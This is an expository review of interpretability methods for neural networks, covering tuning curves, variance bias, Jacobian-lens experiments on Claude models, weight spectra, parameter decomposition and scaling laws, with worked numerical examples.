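Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment, so the recordings are complete and free of noise. They cover ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing.

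Engineers understand this chip as a hierarchy. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as the registers that hold numbers and the unit that does arithmetic. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. A successful analysis would recover at least some of this hierarchy.

Jonas and Kording began with tuning curves, which show how a unit's activity depends on a property of the input or output. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the counts with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness, much as a neuron in the visual system might. But none of the five they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. Their tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game.

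Correlations between pairs of transistors in the chip were very weak, which suggested that the transistors switched independently. Yet the number that switched on at the same moment did not follow the distribution that independence would produce. Brain recordings also show weak pairwise correlations alongside strong collective ones, and neuroscientists often take this combination as a clue to how neurons interact. It is a weak clue, because very simple interactions produce the same combination in the chip.

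Jonas and Kording used non-negative factorisation to reduce the activity of all the chip's transistors to six components, which they compared with 25 signals of known function. Two components followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but knowing about them does not explain how the chip decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. The matches also look somewhat stronger than they are, because the researchers chose six components by hand as the most interpretable number and present the clearest of 150 comparisons.

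Finally, they disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

| Games that failed | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

Ablating a chip's transistors identified some that only Donkey Kong needs. These transistors belong to simple circuits such as adders, which the game happened to need for its opening frame, and are not specialized for Donkey Kong. The ablations correctly identified necessary parts but gave almost no information about what those parts do. This is the most troubling result for research on neural networks, where ablation is the usual way to tell whether a pattern matters.

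Jonas and Kording offer several reasons for the failure. A game uses many operations at once, so none of the measurements isolated a single one. The factorisation was linear, but transistors interact nonlinearly, and it produced a flat list of components although the chip's design is hierarchical. They think they would have done better if they had controlled which code the chip was running, or had known that processors contain adders and looked for one.

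With neural networks, researchers can to some extent write prompts that call for one particular operation, such as counting six months on from August, and look for a structure that a theory predicts, as in the experiment with hidden Markov models. The chip therefore doesn't prove that the same methods must fail on networks. But it is a reason to be cautious about analyses that stop at finding tuned units, components that match known signals, and necessary parts, since the chip had all of these.

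### Equally useful features with unequal variance

The methods can also overlook something that a network does use. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to output two features of each list, one easy and one hard:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

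The letters stand for five different inputs, and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The easy feature copies one input, and the hard feature is 1 if the sum of the other four is odd. The remaining 27 inputs are noise. After training, the network got both features right on every new list.

The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the two outputs. Both features play the same role in that layer. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later discussion of these results, reports that the easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance there and the hard one for only about 5%.

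For example, suppose the easy feature sets unit 1 to 3 or −3, and the hard feature sets unit 2 to 1 or −1. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature has 90% of the total. The two features can still affect the output equally if the output layer's weight for unit 2 is three times its weight for unit 1. Variance depends only on how far apart the activations are, but a feature's effect also depends on the weights applied to them.

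In the trained network, the first two principal components showed two distinct clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better than chance on the hard feature. Training on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into even later components. A t-SNE map made the hard feature somewhat easier to see when there was only one easy feature, but not when there were several.

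Similarity measures have the same weakness. In the two-unit case, the squared distance between two inputs is 36 if they differ only in the easy feature and 4 if they differ only in the hard one. Over many inputs, these squared distances correlate at 0.99 with those in a network that has only the easy feature, and at 0.11 with those in a network that has only the hard one. Likewise, trained networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. Some pairs of networks trained on the same hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network trained on easy ones.

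This complicates the debate over whether networks converge on one representation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that different networks may look alike mainly because the easiest features dominate all of them. They also consider a more optimistic explanation, that learning and efficient computation favour certain representations.

The bias has two main causes. One is that the network learns the easy feature first, almost immediately. Teaching it the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is 1, for example, it can work out "either" and "both" and combine them, or it can work out "X without Y" and "Y without X". These intermediate results account for part of the variance, which a regression on the final answer misses. When the researchers counted the variance explained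 by every combination of the four relevant inputs, and also taught the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the layer's activity serves the hard feature.

Features present in only 10% of the examples also had less variance than features present in half of them. This is partly because a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one, even if both move the activations equally far.

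Complex features do not always account for less variance, so analysts cannot correct for the bias by assuming that they do. In one experiment, shape accounted for most of the variance in a ResNet, a type of image classifier, although colour was easier to learn. With moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, the common training algorithm Adam eventually produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. Sparse autoencoders probably inherit any such bias, because reconstructing the features with the most variance reduces their training loss the most.

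To confirm that the network used both features, the researchers computed a direction for each one, the difference between the activations predicted for "present" and "absent", and added multiples of it to the last hidden layer. Adding the easy feature's direction could flip every easy answer without changing any hard ones. The hard feature's direction did the reverse, except at extreme strengths, and smaller multiples were enough. But the researchers could construct that direction only because they already knew what the hard feature was.

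### Computing on encrypted numbers

In principle, the relation between activations and computation can be much more obscure than this. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A simple version works for addition. To encrypt 3 and 4, we add a random secret key to each and keep only the last two digits. With the keys 58 and 71, the encrypted numbers are 61 and 75. A computer without the keys or the original numbers can add these to get 136 and keep the last two digits, 36. The keys add up to 129, whose last two digits are 29, so we decrypt the result by subtracting 29 from 36 to get 7, the correct sum. Since every key from 0 to 99 is equally likely, 61, 75 and 36 alone give no information about 3, 4 or 7. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation made of additions and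 multiplications.

A probe on a system that computes on homomorphically encrypted data would find nothing, although every step of the calculation is orderly. The example shows that a system need not store the variables it uses in an easily readable form. It is weak evidence about trained networks, because training puts pressure on them to be efficient but not to hide information from an analyst. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits push networks towards simpler formats.

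### Features of the activations and features of the model

Some interpretability researchers distinguish features of the activations, which describe the data table well, from features of the model, which later layers use. Methods that analyze one layer in isolation are designed to find the first kind. Three constructed examples show how the two can differ.

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 2x + y. In all the available data, y happens to equal x². The activations then lie along a curve, and an estimate of their intrinsic dimension would correctly be 1. But the network does not use the curve. If it receives x = 1 and y = 5, which is not on the curve, it still outputs 7. Real text and images contain too many such relationships for any network to learn to use them all. The circle of months is a partial example, since Llama-3.1-8B counts months by ordinary addition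 instead of moving around the circle.

In the second example, a network processes red and blue squares and circles. It represents colour along one direction and shape along a perpendicular one, and later layers read the two separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two active for each object. It could also learn "red square", "red circle", "blue square" and "blue circle", with only one active. If the network's own directions have length 1, the feature activations for each object add up to 2 in the first case and √2, or about 1.41, in the second, so the L1 penalty favours the combinations. This layer's activations contain no evidence of whether later layers read colour and shape separately or in combination.

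The third is a layer of ten neurons that together approximate x². If the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them, only one of ten perpendicular directions affects the output. The other nine are by-products of the calculation. Three neurons are enough to show the problem in numbers:

x² ≈ ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1) + 2 × ReLU(x − 2)

For x = 3, this gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The output is exact at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and linear in between. It depends only on the activations' component along (1, 2, 2), or (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) when scaled to length 1. On those four inputs, PC1 is (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which accounts for 95% of the variance but lies 36 degrees away from that direction. Adding any multiple of (2, −1, 0) to the activations does not change the output.

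A large layer may contain many such calculations. If 40,000 neurons computed 80,000 functions, with ten neurons for each function, each neuron would take part in about 20. An analyst could find many directions that seem related to a task but have no simple role in it.

Proponents of this argument do not consider it decisive, and other researchers have replied that it is useful to describe a network at several levels. Someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a red square may not care whether it stores colour and shape separately. Later layers may also show how the network divides the information, for instance if "red square" and "red circle" have the same effect on them. The proponents answer that this defence would apply equally to the raw neurons, which also contain all the information. If an analyst has to consult later layers to find the right division, the analysis of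 a single layer has not found it. This objection is fair for complete explanations but weaker for monitoring, where a readable approximation is often enough. One response to the problem is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

### What interventions can test

Researchers can also test a candidate pattern by changing it and watching the output. This is a good way to rule out patterns that the network ignores altogether, but it is less good at telling the right direction from one that merely overlaps with it. In the x² example, moving the activations one unit along PC1 raises the output by 2.4, compared with 3 for the direction that matters, so PC1 would pass most tests of causal effect. To discover that PC1 is not quite right, a researcher would have to find a better direction or check whether what is left after removing PC1 still affects the output.

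Ablation has the opposite problem when a network has redundant pathways, because removing any one of them changes little. This was true of the two units that copied the same input and of the six Llama neurons that promote vowel words after "an". Testing every pair of neurons in GPT-2 medium would take about 4.8 billion ablations and would still miss a group of six.

Strong interventions can mislead in another way. Suppose a network answers "yes" whenever a + b is greater than 1, and both a and b are 2. If a researcher sets a to −10, the answer becomes "no" whether b is 2 or 0, so b appears irrelevant. Lampinen and colleagues call this causal preemption and warn that it can make one of several mechanisms look like the only one.

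They also stress that researchers usually choose what to intervene on with tools such as PCA, clustering or regression. If these tools overlook a feature, no one will test it. They mainly recommend starting from a full account of the system's behaviour and checking how much of it the known features explain. In the network with two outputs, changing the easy feature's direction leaves all the hard answers intact, so something else must be producing them. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's behaviours to check in this way.

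### The Jacobian lens

In the x² example, the derivative of the output with respect to the three activations is (1, 2, 2) on every input. This gives the direction that matters, even to someone who doesn't know what the layer computes. Derivatives measure how the rest of the network responds to a change in an activation, and the activation matrix does not contain that information.

The Jacobian lens, the tool that Shone and Dunlap used to interpret neurons' outputs, applies this idea to language models. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, in this case of every unit in the final residual stream with respect to every unit in an earlier layer. It differs from text to text, so the researchers average it:

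J = average of ∂(final residual stream at position t′) / ∂(residual stream of the layer at position t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. If a small increase in one unit raises a final unit by three times that amount in one text and lowers it by the same amount in another, the derivatives are 3 and −1. Their average is 1. Averaging tends to cancel effects that depend on a particular text and preserve general ones.

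The lens reads an activation vector h by multiplying it by J and then applying the model's own final normalisation and final matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, which is high for tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later in the text. Each token also has a direction in the layer, which researchers can use for interventions.

An older method, the logit lens, omits J and applies the last steps directly. It works nearly as well in the last few layers but less well earlier, where the model represents information differently. The tuned lens replaces J with a linear map trained to predict the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, and they think this happens because it relies on correlation instead of causal effects.

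Researchers tested the Jacobian lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the expected new answer on 70% of 50 two-step questions, and on 54% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

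The "spider" direction might have contained some of the direction for "8". To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs.

A part of a vector that holds little of its variance can affect a model's answers more than the rest does. In one experiment, researchers represented each concept by the average activation when a user asks about it, minus the average for other concepts. They then split this vector into a combination of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held a median of 6 to 7% of the vector's variance. In a test where the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it, swapping the lens part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of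 trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

This result supports the point that variance is a poor guide to what the network uses, but the comparison somewhat favours the lens part. The researchers scaled both changes to the same size, although the remainder is normally nearly four times as long, so the result shows how effective each direction is, not how much each part contributes in normal operation. The lens directions are also defined by their effect on words, so it is unsurprising that they control which word the model outputs.

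The two-step questions are a better test because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. For 90 of these questions, the researchers represented the concept by a difference in average activations, without using the lens. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%.

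They also tested whether the remainder acted indirectly, because later layers might detect the new concept in it and write that concept back into the lens directions. They repeated the swap while holding the activation's components along the relevant lens directions at their values from an unmodified run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the effect was indirect. The same technique can help with redundant pathways in general, as long as researchers know which pathway to block.

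A network may not use a pattern that the lens detects for a given task. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the task. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" representation with "French". The model answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. These results held across eight passages. Whether a network uses a representation can therefore depend on the task, and a successful intervention on one task is not evidence about another.

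Broader ablations gave similar results. The researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions was almost unaffected. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in its activations.

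Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) likens these representations to the small part of brain activity that people can describe and use for deliberate reasoning. In an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache find several close similarities to the corresponding theory of the human brain. The validity of the swapping and ablation experiments does not depend on this comparison.

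The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. Because it averages derivatives, it describes only small changes and misses effects that depend on the context. At any layer, the lens directions active at one time account for at most 10% of the variance in the residual stream. Some of the rest is used for grammar and other routine work, which the lens is not designed to find.

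Other researchers have reproduced many of the results in open Qwen and Gemma models. One replication on the much smaller GPT-2 failed, with the logit lens ranking the correct answer higher than the lens under study did in every layer tested. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, analyse the lens under study mathematically as the best local linear approximation to the rest of the network. They find that its readings combine predictions about the near future with a small number of concepts, and report that separating the two makes the correct intermediate concepts much easier to read.

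## How the approach differs from reading weights and from scaling models

The derivatives in the Jacobian lens depend on the network's weights, which determine how later layers respond to an activation. Some researchers study the weights themselves, using few or no recorded activations. Others train larger networks and measure how much performance improves. Both approaches can answer questions that activation statistics cannot, but neither captures everything that activations show.

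### Three kinds of evidence

The first matrix in a feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium connects 1,024 residual-stream units to 4,096 neurons, so it has about 4.2 million weights. A single token produces only 4,096 activations in those neurons, but a recording of these activations grows with every token while the matrix stays the same size. The recording is as large as the matrix after 1,024 tokens and nearly 100,000 times larger after 100 million.

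The weights are the same for every input, and they determine the neurons' activations for any residual-stream vector, including vectors that no text would ever produce. Researchers can record activations only for the inputs they run through the network, but they can inspect a neuron's weights even if none of those inputs activate it.

| | Activation analysis | Weight analysis | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
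| What goes in | A trained network and a set of inputs | A trained network's weights, sometimes with inputs | Parameters, training data and computing power |
| What comes out | Distributions, directions, clusters and similarity scores | Spectra, or components that each do part of the work | New models, and a curve of loss against size |
| What it leaves out | Inputs outside the recording, and whether later layers use a pattern | What the numbers stand for, unless inputs supply it | What a model represents and how it computes |

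### Weight spectra as a guide to quality

The simplest weight analysis resembles PCA. The analyst computes the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where W is a weight matrix. In an untrained network the weights are random, so the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. For a matrix of the shape used in GPT-2 medium, nearly all the eigenvalues would lie between 0.25 and 2.25 times their average.

Training changes this spectrum. Martin and Mahoney, in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), described a series of phases, from a nearly random spectrum to one with a heavy tail, meaning that a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. They speculated that all large, well-trained networks would have heavy tails. A common way to describe the tail is a power law:

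density of eigenvalues at λ ∝ λ^−α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 2, one in 10 eigenvalues in the tail is more than ten times the smallest, but if α is 4, only one in 1,000 is. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019), Martin and Mahoney reported that measures based on α predict trends in the accuracy of trained networks. Such predictions would be useful because companies often publish a model's weights but not its training data. Later work treated values of α between 2 and 6 as a sign of good training, and researchers have used α to decide which layers to shrink or train faster.

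In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested whether α is related to performance. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8, and accuracy averaged 97%. They then replaced the values in one layer at a time, either with that layer's values from before training or with new random values.

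Restoring the starting values in any of the three middle layers reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points, but often moved α far outside the supposedly good range. Drawing new random values for any layer reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing, yet many of these networks kept an α of about 5. In GPT-2 and GPT-2 Large, the rank correlation between a randomised layer's α and the model's accuracy was only −0.04 and −0.13. Networks trained with α held between 18 and 20 reached 90% accuracy, about the same as those with α held between 2 and 6.

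Some related measures fail for the simpler reason that they depend on the scale of each layer's weights. Doubling all the weights in one ReLU layer and halving those in the next does not change the function the network computes (leaving out biases). But it quadruples the first layer's eigenvalues and cuts the second layer's to a quarter, which changes any measure based on their size. Mason-Williams and colleagues concentrated on the exponent α because this rescaling does not affect it.

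A defence of weight spectra had appeared a month earlier. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, derive a different measure from Bayesian statistics, using only the last layer. Up to a constant, it is

½ log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues),

with lower values predicting a better model. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the means are 2.5 and 2, so the measure is ½ log 1.25, or 0.11. Doubling all the weights leaves it unchanged. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.71 for a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models.

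The language-model results are weak evidence because, with six models, rank correlations at least that strong in either direction would occur by chance about 18% and 10% of the time. The measure also failed for vision transformers and for image classifiers that used dropout before the last layer. During training, its correlations with test error were 0.93 to 0.99, but these results depended on test data, even though the measure is meant to work without data, because Wilson and colleagues had set one of its constants using the point at which test error was lowest.

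The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Mason-Williams and colleagues did not test the newer measure, and replacing a layer creates networks that ordinary training would never produce. A spectrum could still distinguish good models from bad ones among normally trained networks. But their experiments are strong evidence that an α in the right range neither causes nor guarantees good performance. They also suggest that trained networks often fall in that range partly because most start from similar random weights.

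### Splitting weights into components

A spectrum summarises a whole weight matrix but does not explain what the matrix does. Parameter decomposition is more ambitious and tries to write the weights as a sum of components that each carry out one part of the network's computation. One motive for it was the concern that analysing activations may find patterns the network does not use.

The earlier example of superposition, with three features in two units, shows the idea. The weights that write features A, B and C into the two units are

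| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

If an input contains only A, the network uses only the first column. We can therefore split the table into three components, each with one column kept and the others set to zero. The components add up to the original weights, most inputs need only one or two of them, and each is about as simple as a matrix can be.

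*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) turned these three requirements into a training objective. Its attribution-based method uses gradients to estimate which components matter most for an input, then trains those few components to reproduce the network's output on their own. In a network that represented five features in two units, the recovered columns had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to the true ones but were about 11% too short. In a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of another component's function.

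All these networks were toys, and the method could not easily go further because every component took as much memory as the whole network. It also required the analyst to guess how many components an input needs. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, solved both problems. Their components are rank-one matrices, each the product of a column u and a row v. Such a piece reads the input x along one direction and writes along another:

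output of one piece = u × (v · x)

For the GPT-2 medium matrix, a piece has 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,120 numbers instead of 4.2 million.

A small auxiliary network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for the current input. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. In simplified form, the objective is to minimise

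(difference between W and the sum of the pieces)² + β₁ × (change in the network's output) + β₂ × (sum of g^p over all pieces).

The last term pushes importances towards zero, and the middle term stops this when a piece is necessary. Shrinking the pieces at random, instead of removing all the unimportant ones together, detects pieces that cancel each other. If one piece adds 3 to the output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged but removing only one changes it, so the method has to count both as important.

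This version recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in harder ones. Christensen and Smith (2025) then applied it to GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, but used only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces. Suppressing one or two of them made the model much less likely to name the right sport in one sentence and had little effect on the other.

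### A whole language model in pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first in this line of work to decompose a full language model. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, of which about 28 million are outside the token vectors. Their main change was adding an adversary, an algorithm that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal does the most damage.

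They made 38,912 pieces available for 24 matrices. About 10,000 were still in use after training, and each token needed 205 on average. Increasing the number of available pieces by up to eight times hardly changed the number in use, whereas the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. This is an advantage over dictionaries of activations, which can keep splitting one feature into ever narrower ones.

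Many pieces have a recognisable role. One is active on the word "it", and another on words such as "and" and "or". In attention, a single computation may extend over several heads. For example, one query piece and one key piece together make several heads in the same layer attend to the tokens just before the current one. Removing the query piece greatly reduced this attention. An analyst who studied each head separately would have seen that several do similar things, but would have missed the computation they share.

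The decomposition is still incomplete. After the adversary had searched for 20 steps, the model's predictions differed moderately from the originals (a divergence of 0.83). After 320 steps the divergence was 40, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. The researchers do not know how much robustness to require, because a strong enough adversary can also exploit harmless noise. They can trace which pieces influence which, but cannot yet describe what happens when several pieces combine at a neuron's nonlinearity.

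*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), by a separate group, decomposed one matrix in each of three models. The test gave a language model five passages, four that activated a given piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. For the adversarial method's pieces, it succeeded 37% of the time in GPT-2 small, 20% in Gemma-2-2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B, compared with 20% for guessing. These results cast doubt on the developers' claim four months earlier, in a May 2026 post narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), that the approach was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

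The method proposed by Cao and colleagues scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It learns a sparse dictionary of activations together with the pieces of the matrix, and switches each piece on only when its paired dictionary entry is active. Training compares the result with the matrix's own output instead of the whole network's, which may be many layers away. Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. They recovered much of a known circuit that selects which of two names should come next, and found a piece for NBC, ABC and Fox that feeds into another for news in general.

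However, the new objective no longer requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, and the researchers show that transcoders, which imitate a layer using learned features, are a special case of their framework. The most scalable form of weight decomposition so far therefore also relies on activations more than the others do.

### What weights leave out

The argument for studying weights is that they contain the entire function, including behaviour that no recording has captured. The counterargument is that weights don't show what the function's inputs and outputs represent. A unit that computes 2a − b has the same weights whether a and b are temperatures or prices. Someone could understand all of a classifier's arithmetic without knowing what its two classes are, and whether the classifier is safe to use may depend on what those classes are.

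This objection applies only partly to language models, because every token has its own starting vector and its own row in the final matrix. These serve as labels, so researchers can estimate from weights alone which words a neuron promotes, though units in the middle of the network have no such labels.

Parameter decomposition gets its labels from text. A piece's importance is defined for a particular input, and Braun and colleagues point out that the components do not capture directions along which there are no activations. The method therefore misses any mechanism that the chosen text does not activate, as a recording of activations would. Only analyses that use no inputs, such as spectra, avoid this limitation, but they reveal the least about what a network computes.

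### Scaling laws

Scaling starts from a different question: how much better will a network become if we make it larger and train it on more data? Researchers train a series of models, measure each one's loss, and fit a curve. A common form is

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants estimated from the series. Each of the two fractions is a power law.

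Suppose E is 1.7, A and B are both 400, a is 0.34 and b is 0.28. A model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of

1.7 + 0.35 + 0.52 = 2.57.

Multiplying both N and D by ten takes about 100 times as much computing power and lowers the prediction to 1.7 + 0.16 + 0.27 = 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it only to 1.92. The improvement is predictable, but each further reduction of the same size takes more computing power.

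Wilson and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2022 as evidence that scaling laws describe large language models well, but add that the theory behind them is poorly understood. The laws are still useful because a developer can fit the curve to cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive one before training it.

The curve does not show what the models represent. The 7-billion-parameter models with and without massive activations had almost the same prediction error, so comparing their losses would not have revealed the difference. Loss is also averaged over all tokens, so a new skill that lowers the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000 would lower the average by only 0.00005.

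Scaling produces a more capable model, whereas activation analysis can explain part of a model but doesn't change it. Either can succeed without the other, so success at one is not an argument against the other.

### Where the approaches meet

Many studies combine activation analysis with weight analysis. Researchers found massive activations by recording them, and used the weights of a few neurons to explain how they arise. Researchers also identified universal neurons by comparing activations, then used output weights to determine which words those neurons promote.

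In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) combine weights and activations in a single statistic. They multiply each weight by the activation that passes through it, record which connections carry an unusually large share, and measure how much these connections differ between classes of images. For the classifier InceptionV3, the average difference was 0.008 before training, 0.365 after normal training, and 0.012 in a version that had memorised randomly shuffled labels. Measures based on activations alone did not separate the networks consistently.

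Scaling curves can also help measure how much of a model an interpretation captures. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced their model's weights with all the learned pieces, loss rose from 2.71 to 2.72. With only the important pieces for each token, it was 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.72 after 82% of its training and 2.94 after 12%. By this standard, a description with a loss close to the original model's may still leave out most of what the model gained in the later part of training.

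Finally, researchers can plot a pattern in activations against model size, as in the power law for neurons that match across networks. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate human concepts more cleanly, and that more training data brings their representations closer to human labels. But the company trained these models with constraints designed to make them interpretable, so the trend may not hold for other models.
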